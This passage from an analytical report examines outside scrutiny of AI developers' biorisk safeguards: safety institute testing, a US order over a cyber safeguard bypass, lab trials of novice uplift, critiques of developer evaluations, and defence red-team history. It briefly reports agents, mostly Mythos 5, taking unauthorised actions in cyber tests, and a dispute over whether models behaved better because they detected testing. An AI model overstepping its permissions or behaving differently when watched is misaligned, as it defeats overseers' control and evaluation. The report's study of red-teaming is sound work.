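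UK AISI and CAISI were also testing Anthropic's classifiers in 2025, while the contractor platforms had no biology classifiers. The institutes had the design documents for the safeguards, but the people who wrote those documents probably didn't know about the gap either. Nothing public suggests that either institute learned of it. The difference may be that UK AISI tested OpenAI's whole product, while Anthropic's account mostly describes attempts to get past a classifier that was switched on.

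Anthropic credits the institutes with "pressure-testing our assumptions" and pointing out where its threat models needed more evidence. This sounds more like a red cell's work than anything else in either company's account. But Anthropic gives no example, so the assumptions could have been about attackers or how quickly the company would respond to an alert.

UK AISI has challenged some assumptions that many developers share, without naming any developer. Developers often treat a novice's lack of laboratory skill as an obstacle that written advice can't remove. According to Transformer, the institute's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help. If that holds for the tasks an attacker would face, a threat model that assumes novices will fail at laboratory work is too optimistic. The institute has said it hopes to publish more of this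 research. Others would need it to assess how hard the tasks were and to learn how many people took part.

In October 2026 UK AISI turned to safeguards for specialised biological tools. It found that removing dangerous data before training an open protein model was effective and selective but not necessarily durable, since further training may restore what the filter removed. Another safeguard is managed access, which means letting only approved people use a tool. AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, an attacker may not need approved access.

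Neither institute is publicly known to have told a developer that it had chosen the wrong attacker, underestimated the attacker's resources or put the chance of an attempt too low, though either may have done so in private. Classified intelligence could help with these assumptions more than with any others.

UK AISI's researchers are not given information about how the leading models are made and trained, according to The Star. METR's most useful discovery at Anthropic came from asking about training. An institute without that information can find out what a model does, but it is less likely to notice that a company has misunderstood its own training.

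### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and offered the more permissive Mythos 5 to a smaller group. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June. The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers.

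According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the order as the first known use of US export controls in this way. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the official justification referred to technologies essential to American national security.

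The dispute did concern a misuse assumption. Anthropic had released a model with strong hacking abilities on the assumption that its safeguards would keep ordinary users from accessing the most dangerous ones. The government appears to have thought the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic believed. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about how much a narrow bypass matters. Anthropic's assumption that an attacker needs help over weeks or months was about biology. In cybersecurity, a single answer can be very useful to an attacker, who may need only one previously unknown flaw in widely used software. So the government could have been right to worry even if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic believed.

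The order addressed this objection poorly because it named only foreign nationals, while a bypass that works for a foreign user would also work for an American criminal. The government may have used export controls simply because they were the most readily available legal tool. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also already bad. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to supply a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell how far a security flaw motivated the order.

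Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, but according to mattsbiodefense (2026), in the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things*, the model still had very strong classifiers and refused anything remotely related to biology. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations after a government review, though UK AISI could still test it. Mattsbiodefense objected more to how the government had acted than to its security concerns, complaining that officials made enforceable decisions case by case and mostly alone. He saw the same pattern in the staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer.

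CAISI's role is unclear. The order came from its parent, the Commerce Department, and CAISI looks for jailbreaks of cyber safeguards, but nothing published attributes the finding to it. If CAISI supplied the evidence, developers now have a reason to be careful about what they show a voluntary partner. Otherwise, the department acted on a safeguard question with no public sign that it consulted its own experts.

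Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had tested both models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Any findings it made about the bypass are not public. The head of South Korea's institute said that when safety institutes from several countries met in Seoul in July, delegates asked for earlier access to relevant American information before the US government took similar action again (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026).

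### Britain loses access and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Before release, it gave the model to American organisations comparable to UK AISI but not to UK AISI itself, and it did not publicly explain why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That same month, the EU's cybersecurity agency received only the older Mythos 5. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

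In the British government's first reply, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, as IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports. UK AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

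Later in September, news reports said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents this request as the reason for Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed it, and UK AISI had received GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

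On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. LBC credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October he announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. He also admitted that a country relying on another's technology could not count on keeping its access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

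The lost weeks mattered for biosecurity as well as diplomacy. The chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew criticism that September because Anthropic had disclosed no outside check, and UK AISI has the staff to do one. A test after release could still find a problem, but as Ticong points out, it would come too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

### Free of the companies' money, subject to ministers

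A government institute can criticise a developer without losing a fee. It can also combine machine learning expertise with knowledge of real adversaries, which was part of UK AISI's case for state evaluators from the beginning. Anthropic makes the same case and lists intelligence analysis and threat modelling among the skills governments bring. A contracted evaluator such as METR or SecureBio would struggle to offer either advantage in full.

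How an institute uses this freedom depends on the government it answers to. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on security risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed no longer to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, justified the change partly by the need to address risks from malicious users and from the models themselves. The narrower mandate probably helped the institute's work on misuse, since chemical, biological and cyber threats remained central, but the change also showed that ministers could alter at short notice which harms the institute examines.

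AISI says its safeguards work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. Xander Davies, who leads one of its red teams, says that companies fix what his team reports. But a tester who meets a company every week to improve its product may become attached to that product. The Defense Science Board's worry about the relationship between red teams and the people they challenge applies here, even though no money passes between AISI and the developers.

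Staff move between UK AISI and the companies it tests in both directions. The institute employs former staff of OpenAI and Google, and many of its employees turned down far larger salaries to join. Pay below the senior leadership is capped at £145,000 a year. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which implies they will leave, and the obvious next employers are the companies they have been testing. The institute has dealt strictly with one conflict of interest. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, which he called an expensive choice. However, it is harder to require staff to give up future employers than to sell shares, and people who have worked inside a laboratory are often the ones who know what to ask.

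Parliament has taken up a related case. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford doesn't run UK AISI, but the letter shows how small the circle of people advising the British government on AI is.

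UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. This is sensible for biological weapons, and the institute says it withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes further and avoids comparing named models or developers, so readers learn that every system had weaknesses but not which company had claimed otherwise.

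UK AISI has been more open about cyberattacks and about its own mistakes. It published findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. In summer 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its own cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet with the developers' cyber safeguards off. In October it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The disagreement was about model behaviour, not misuse, but it shows that the institute will contradict a company it depends on for access.

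Parliament has had trouble getting answers from UK AISI. The Commons business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a response, which proposed a date when the committee's members would be away. The committee's chair complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). By contrast, companies that test with UK AISI have sometimes met its staff every week.

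## Critics who worked from public evidence

Developers and outsiders have long disagreed about whether a novice could do the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. Some of that work seems to depend on tacit knowledge, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If no text can teach this, a chatbot that writes excellent instructions adds little danger. Outsiders can study the question without a developer's permission because it is mostly about people and laboratories.

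OpenAI relied partly on this assumption in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company found that dangerous information was already easy to get online, yet bioterrorism was rare. It inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be something else, such as laboratory access or microbiology expertise. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review co-written by Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, similarly concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed.

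### The argument that hands-on skill is a weak barrier

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) made the most direct criticism of the assumption. They argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and poor benchmarks, and so may create a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey begin with a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. They assert that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post on their paper, explains that his notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices between alternatives, so he did much more than follow a recipe.

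Brent and McKelvey break technical success into elements that a model can describe in words, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. They tested this in conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. In a June 2025 preprint, they also warned that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to make a meaningful difference.

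One successful bomber shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without a teacher. His case doesn't show how often amateurs succeed, and those who gave up left fewer records. Because he succeeded without a chatbot, his case suggests that hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than many people think, but it doesn't show that AI lowers that barrier further.

The conversations with the models have a different weakness. Brent and McKelvey treat knowledge as no longer tacit once someone can put it into words, so a model's good description of a laboratory step is enough to show that the step isn't tacit. But a beginner can read a perfect description of how to play a violin passage and still be unable to play it. Brent and McKelvey could also recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a novice might not manage.

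### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using harmless materials.

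Participants received goals but no training or instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
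| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues found no sign of a benefit on the main outcome, but the AI group got further on average. More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

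So few novices finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance of detecting it was only 73%.

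Some of the results support Brent and McKelvey. Five people completed all the core tasks in eight weeks without AI or a teacher. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices can watch videos even if text alone perhaps cannot teach these skills, and a threat model that treats tacit knowledge as a firm barrier leaves out this way of learning.

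The AI group had more trouble with a task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials, because the models often got both wrong. The problem was faulty written information rather than poor manual skill. AI seems to have helped most in the areas where it should help least if the tacit-knowledge argument were right.

Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and let participants do them separately. A real attacker would have to find the equipment, connect the steps and avoid attention, but could have more than eight weeks and might be much more determined than a paid volunteer.

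### What the trial shows about later models

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Developers have since released much stronger models, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with any of them.

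Later models could change the result if they make fewer of the mistakes with sequences and materials that held back the AI group. The result could also change if people get better at using the models. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although troubleshooting often depends on what an experiment looks like. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone may not help.

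Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it would be a poor basis for concluding the same about a late-2026 model. The UK AI Security Institute's internal laboratory studies may point to a larger effect, but too little about them is public to compare them properly.

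The laboratory trial can also correct conclusions drawn from the developers' written tests. In Anthropic's planning trial, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The laboratory trial, which included Opus 4 among other models, found an estimated benefit of 1.4 times for a typical task. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a gain in planning shrinks when people have to do the laboratory work.

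### Who paid for each study

Hong and colleagues received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, and from two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. They could comment on the design but had no authority over it. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies also helped with the study's design and operations.

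The companies had an interest in a reassuring result, and their industry body paid for part of the research. To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, had an independent statistician assign participants to groups, assessed the work without knowing who had used AI, and published their analysis code. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the laboratory sessions ended but before learning which participants were in which group, and they disclosed the change.

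RAND's summary of Brent and McKelvey's paper does not name a funder. A philanthropic commitment through the Audacious Project supports *Canary*, a separate RAND project that develops pre-release tests for models, but this does not show who paid for the paper. RAND has an institutional interest in the subject because it builds evaluations, and Brent and McKelvey recommend better benchmarks. However, other RAND researchers reported the opposite conclusion in January 2024, that chatbots had not significantly improved teams' plans for a biological attack, so RAND doesn't seem to impose a single view on its authors.

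### How much the developers' tests measure

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use cheaper tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg compared the published biology tests of eight companies for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run such tests. Meta had reported some testing of Llama 4 but gave almost no details.

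For the other three, Ho and Berg counted how many of the tests were benchmarks, meaning sets of closed questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up four of ten tests (40%) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four (50%) for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five (80%) for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts are so small that one more test could have moved OpenAI's figure to 40% or 60%.

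Models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most public benchmarks. Ho and Berg thought a low score was good evidence that a model posed little additional risk, but that a high score was ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of the real work. ProtocolQA, the test that OpenAI adapted for its gpt-oss assessment, uses published laboratory procedures with errors deliberately added. Ho and Berg pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

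Ho and Berg also found problems by reading closely. Anthropic had defined "significant additional risk" in its planning trial as five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so a model's users would have had to score 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, no model could cross the threshold, however dangerous it was. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg could not determine whether this was the case.

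Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests revealed so little. They still considered the risk plausible, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They also called for laboratory trials, but warned that even these might not settle the matter.

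### An older dispute about statistics

In January 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant and described the effect as mild at most.

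Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of AI companies, objected to how OpenAI had reached that verdict. The company had used a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test when researchers run many of them. Twenty tests at the usual 5% level will produce about one false alarm on average even if there is nothing to find, and the correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups. If it counted all 50 combinations, each result would have had to be significant at the 0.1% level.

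Marcus argued that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and that this question needed no statistical correction. OpenAI had conceded much of this in a footnote, writing that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. The correction makes sense for deciding which tasks GPT-4 helped with, but Marcus had the better argument on the overall question that most readers cared about.

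Some of Marcus's other claims were weaker. He noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's level of concern on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have reached that level anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coin flips coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to be slightly stronger, it could have come out ahead on all of them.

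He also inferred that experts were a greater worry than non-experts. But OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The study therefore could not show which group would gain more from the same model.

OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to Marcus. It had already written in the study that ordinary significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a real danger could be much worse. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepted that the correction had decided the result but added that OpenAI had tested only whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. OpenAI's conclusion about "biological threat creation" may therefore have been overstated whichever statistics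 it used.

### Four companies' safeguards compared

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) noted that by the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. They now said the models might have such abilities and that safeguards made release acceptable. This argument depended less on hands-on skill and much more on the classifiers and the security of the model files.

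Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, compared what the four companies had published.

| Company | Blocking misuse by users | Preventing theft of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan and decent evidence, the best of the four | Claimed to stop organised criminals, but excluded many insiders |
| OpenAI | A reasonable plan and decent evidence | Said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, without saying which attackers it could stop |
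| Google DeepMind | Used classifiers but published almost nothing about them | A credible claim to meet the second of RAND's five levels, which he thought too low |
| xAI | Mentioned "filters" without explaining them | Claimed to stop motivated non-state attackers, which he found very implausible |

The comparison showed that Anthropic and OpenAI had published more about their classifiers than Google DeepMind had. A reader of Google DeepMind's report alone might have assumed that its secrecy was normal. Stein-Perlman also compared Anthropic's current policy with an earlier version and found that the company had excluded insiders with access to the relevant systems from its security standard shortly before it had to meet that standard. He presumed that it could not meet the old version. Outsiders could see the new wording but not the reason for it, as with the later change to CB-2.

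In August 2025, he wrote that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if they were switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were on all the time. He published this about three months into a period when Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on its contractor platforms. He was able to raise the question from public documents alone, but only someone inside Anthropic could have answered it.

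Later graders had the same difficulty. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the companies it assessed. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, also surveys the companies about their practices. Anthropic did not disclose the classifier gap until August. A comparison can reward a company for publishing good evidence, but it will also do so when the evidence leaves out something the company hasn't noticed or disclosed yet.

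### What the critics stood to gain

None of these critics needed a developer's approval to publish, but they had other interests. Marcus writes a newsletter and is known as an opponent of the AI industry, and a study that "should leave you more worried than comforted" suits both roles. He seems committed to opposing the companies rather than to arguing that AI is powerful. He often argues that these models are less capable than their makers claim, but here he argued that GPT-4 was more useful than OpenAI had admitted.

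Stein-Perlman was probably less likely to exaggerate because he considers misuse by ordinary users a relatively small problem and worries more about stolen models and AI systems with goals of their own. The incentives behind *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* are the opposite, because Cohere develops language models and would benefit if regulators worried less about them. The paper's argument may still be right, but it is not a disinterested academic verdict.

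The prospect of a job at an AI developer is a less visible influence. OpenAI ended its 2024 study by inviting readers to apply to join the team that produced it. Dillon Leet, who co-wrote that study, is listed as Anthropic staff in Hong and colleagues' acknowledgements. Walsh noted that OpenAI's salaries for safety roles started above the top of the US government's general pay scale. A young researcher who hopes for such a job has a reason to keep criticism polite, or perhaps to make it impressive enough to attract attention.

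Researchers who need more than public documents may also depend on companies for free credits or for models without safeguards. Walsh wrote in 2024 that people will suspect the results if companies pay for research on their own models, but that funding from elsewhere does not give a university or non-profit access to an unreleased or modified model. Hong and colleagues got both the money and the unfiltered models, with much help from the industry.

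The critics also know one another. Ho and Berg thanked Luca Righetti, who became a senior author of the laboratory trial, and two people who later served on the committee that judged whether its participants had followed the protocol. This is normal in a small field, and the specialists' comments probably improved the work. But Ho and Berg's call for laboratory trials and Hong and colleagues' emphasis on the need for them come from connected groups.

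### Testing without an invitation

Marcus, Ho, Berg and Stein-Perlman needed only documents for their critiques. Outsiders who want to check whether a classifier works have to send it dangerous requests, which look like an attack to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for testers they have invited, but an uninvited researcher who sent the same requests could lose their account partway through the research. Even innocent users can trigger the filters. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post described Claude cutting off a conversation about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because it mentioned genetically engineered characters.

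Testers also face legal risk. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a tester may be breaching a contract. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy covers research into security flaws, and it is unclear whether asking a chatbot about pathogens would count.

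In 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" to researchers who act in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies would promise not to take legal action against these researchers and would protect their accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, so that a company could not choose only sympathetic ones. In biology, a malicious user could claim to be a researcher, so vetting would have to be strict enough to stop this without excluding everyone who lacks a well-known employer.

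Formal outside scrutiny in 2026 is still mostly by invitation. Neither Anthropic's July policy nor the European Commission's power to appoint experts protects researchers who test without an invitation. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey has a section on external testing before release but none specifically on legal protection for independent researchers.

Outsiders can avoid some of these risks by testing open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can suspend their accounts. Llama 3.1, one of the three models that Brent and McKelvey questioned, is open-weight. Such tests can show what an attacker could do with a freely available model, but not whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers are switched on.

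## American defence red teams and the guidance drawn from them

In 2003 the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed the Pentagon's red teams. Its chairman, William Schneider, called the department's record of using them "mixed at best". The Pentagon had long faced a problem that AI companies now have, which is that few people know a plan well enough to review it and are also independent of its owners.

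The Board's definition of red teams included groups that play an enemy, devil's advocates who criticise a plan or offer an alternative, and senior advisers who give a leader an independent opinion. Most of these are red cells, although many defence writers use "red cell" only for a group that plays the enemy.

The Board's central claim was that red teams must manage the tradeoff between independence and interaction with blue. A red team that meets blue every week learns how the system works but may start to share blue's assumptions. Without that contact, it keeps its own view but may criticise a plan that blue has already changed. The Board described access as something a sponsor can vary and did not recommend one level for every team. The Pentagon's missile defence organisation had varied it a great deal.

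### Five causes of failure

The Defense Science Board says some red teams fail because they don't take their assignment seriously. The sponsor may be at fault, since members of the Board's task force said they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams. But a clear assignment can still be a bad one. OpenAI's precise rules for the gpt-oss reviewers excluded anything that would take more than 14 business days.

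Other teams lose their independence because the bureaucracy captures them or because they try to guess what the sponsor wants. If a sponsor has publicly defended a launch date, for example, a team that hopes for another assignment may soften a finding that would delay the launch. Rules on pay and publication do little to prevent this, because nobody outside the team has interfered and its members may sincerely think they are being realistic.

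Two of the causes of failure are that a red team is too far removed from the decision or from the blue team. The Board remarked that the department had no need to pay for sideline critics because there were plenty already. If nobody in charge listens to a red team, it needs a better reporting line, but if it misunderstands the system, it needs more time with the engineers.

The remaining cause is leaking. The Board believes that a team that gives its findings to outsiders destroys the integrity of the process and loses the confidence of decision makers. This advice fits AI reviewers poorly because they rely on publication.

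Red teams that play an enemy can also fail by assuming the enemy thinks as they do. OpenAI's panel of biology experts ran a similar risk when its members estimated how much a model would help a novice.

The Board's main remedy was "top cover", protection by someone senior enough to make sure that others consider the team's findings, though they need not accept them. It also warned that leaders often call in a red team after they have spent too much money to change course easily, but that a harsh review at the beginning can end work on a promising idea. The Board thought that an organisation's culture might matter more than any of this, and that the organisations most in need of red teams often have a culture hostile to them.

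### Missile defence teams with different access

The Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors had used red teams for almost two decades. One common task was to think of countermeasures, such as decoys, that could help enemy missiles get past the defence. The Defense Science Board describes four arrangements.

| Team | Access | What it could find | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based teams | Typically little contact with blue | Sets of countermeasures an enemy might deploy, now or later | Little |
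| Capability-based teams | Continuous, detailed exchange with blue | Weaknesses in the system and in blue's assumptions about the threat | None reported, and the exchange was hard to sustain |
| A team of UK citizens | Unclassified US sources and all foreign sources, with no contact with blue | How much a foreign outsider could learn about the system | None reported |
| Small groups of young engineers | No classified information about the system | What people without special expertise could build | Unclear to the Board |

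The threat-based teams had little influence partly because of how the programme used their work. Engineers had to design the system to defeat the "design-to" threats, which came from intelligence. The red teams' ideas generally became "evaluate-to" threats, which the programme used for assessment and which tended to have much less effect. An AI developer could similarly test a reviewer's scenario but leave it out of the release criteria.

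The capability-based teams came closest to challenging a threat model, because they were as interested in blue's assumptions about the enemy as in the system's capabilities. The Board had the impression that such teams had been hard to keep going despite good intentions. It doesn't explain why, but continuous exchange takes a lot of blue's time, and engineers may not enjoy showing a critic their weaknesses. The agency's director was trying to help by limiting the red team to certain critical issues and appointing a prominent "white team" to bring the two sides together.

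The Board does not report any findings from the British team. Like outsiders who study AI companies' published reports, the team could work out what the public evidence revealed but could not ask blue whether it had understood that evidence correctly.

The young engineers belonged to the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, set up after a 1992 task force worried that the missile defence programme was overlooking simple countermeasures. About half a dozen junior officers and government civilians, most of them with recent engineering degrees, took on each mission. They used commercial software and electronics and standard machine tools, and often built what they designed. The programme completed more than a dozen missions, each with different people, and several of the countermeasures worked in flight tests.

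Keeping classified information from these engineers made their results more useful. If they had known the system's secrets, a working countermeasure would have shown only what an insider could do. The laboratory trial of AI models used novices for much the same reason. But even flying a countermeasure did not guarantee a response, and the Board could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence. The Board's report was unclassified, so it may have had to leave out some changes.

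Outsiders also gave the missile defence organisations what the Board called "free red teaming". Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed photographs and other evidence of Patriot missile intercepts in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Union of Concerned Scientists published a technical study of countermeasures in April 2000. The Board thought the 1998 Rumsfeld Commission, which Congress had created, was perhaps the outside effort that most affected the programme's management.

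### The submarine security programme

In the early 1970s, the US Navy set up a programme to look for ways the Soviet Union might put American nuclear missile submarines at risk. The programme was still running when the Defense Science Board reviewed it and judged it a success.

Unlike most of the missile defence teams, the submarine team had access to the details of the system it was challenging, which the Board called vital for this work. It also had stable funding and highly competent people. It answered to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management line and could order corrections, so the team could work closely with the programme without having to please its managers.

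The team had another advantage that an AI company would find hard to copy. The Navy also hunts submarines, so anything the team learned about finding American ones could help it find Soviet ones. The Board calls the Navy's anti-submarine programmes a "shadow" customer. Part of the Navy therefore wanted the team to find weaknesses, even when the submarine programme would have preferred not to hear about them.

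The team's questions were also easier to settle than many questions about misuse, because it judged threats by physical principles and by what was feasible at sea, not by an enemy's culture or politics. A well-placed team reviewing a misuse threat model could similarly check whether a safeguard classifier covers every route to the AI model. But even full access to an AI company's systems would not show whether a terrorist group will try to make a weapon.

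From the mid-1980s the programme concentrated on evaluating intelligence findings, and it later examined terrorism and security in port. The time submarines had to be able to survive also grew, from hours during the Cold War to days or months afterwards. A team that had kept repeating its original Soviet scenarios would have become much less useful.

The programme's long life is still weak evidence that it worked, because a captured team that never upset anyone could also keep its funding for thirty years. The Board names no vulnerability that the programme found, presumably because such findings were secret. The Navy does not seem to have extended the approach. According to CIMSEC's *Intel Owns Red*, the Navy devoted no meaningful extra resources to red teaming in the two decades after the Board's report.

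### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise to try out new ways of fighting. Its commander, General William Kernan, promised reporters on 18 July that the opposing force (OPFOR) would be relatively unconstrained. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) quotes him as saying, "This is free play. The OPFOR has the ability to win here."

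Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded that force. Early in the game he launched a pre-emptive strike on a fleet of 16 American ships, according to OODA Loop. The strike succeeded, but the organisers restored the ships and carried on. By Van Riper's account, officials then ordered his side to reveal where some of its units were, avoid using certain weapons, switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that blue could destroy them, and let troop-carrying aircraft arrive safely. Van Riper told the *Army Times* that the promised free play had become a scripted exercise.

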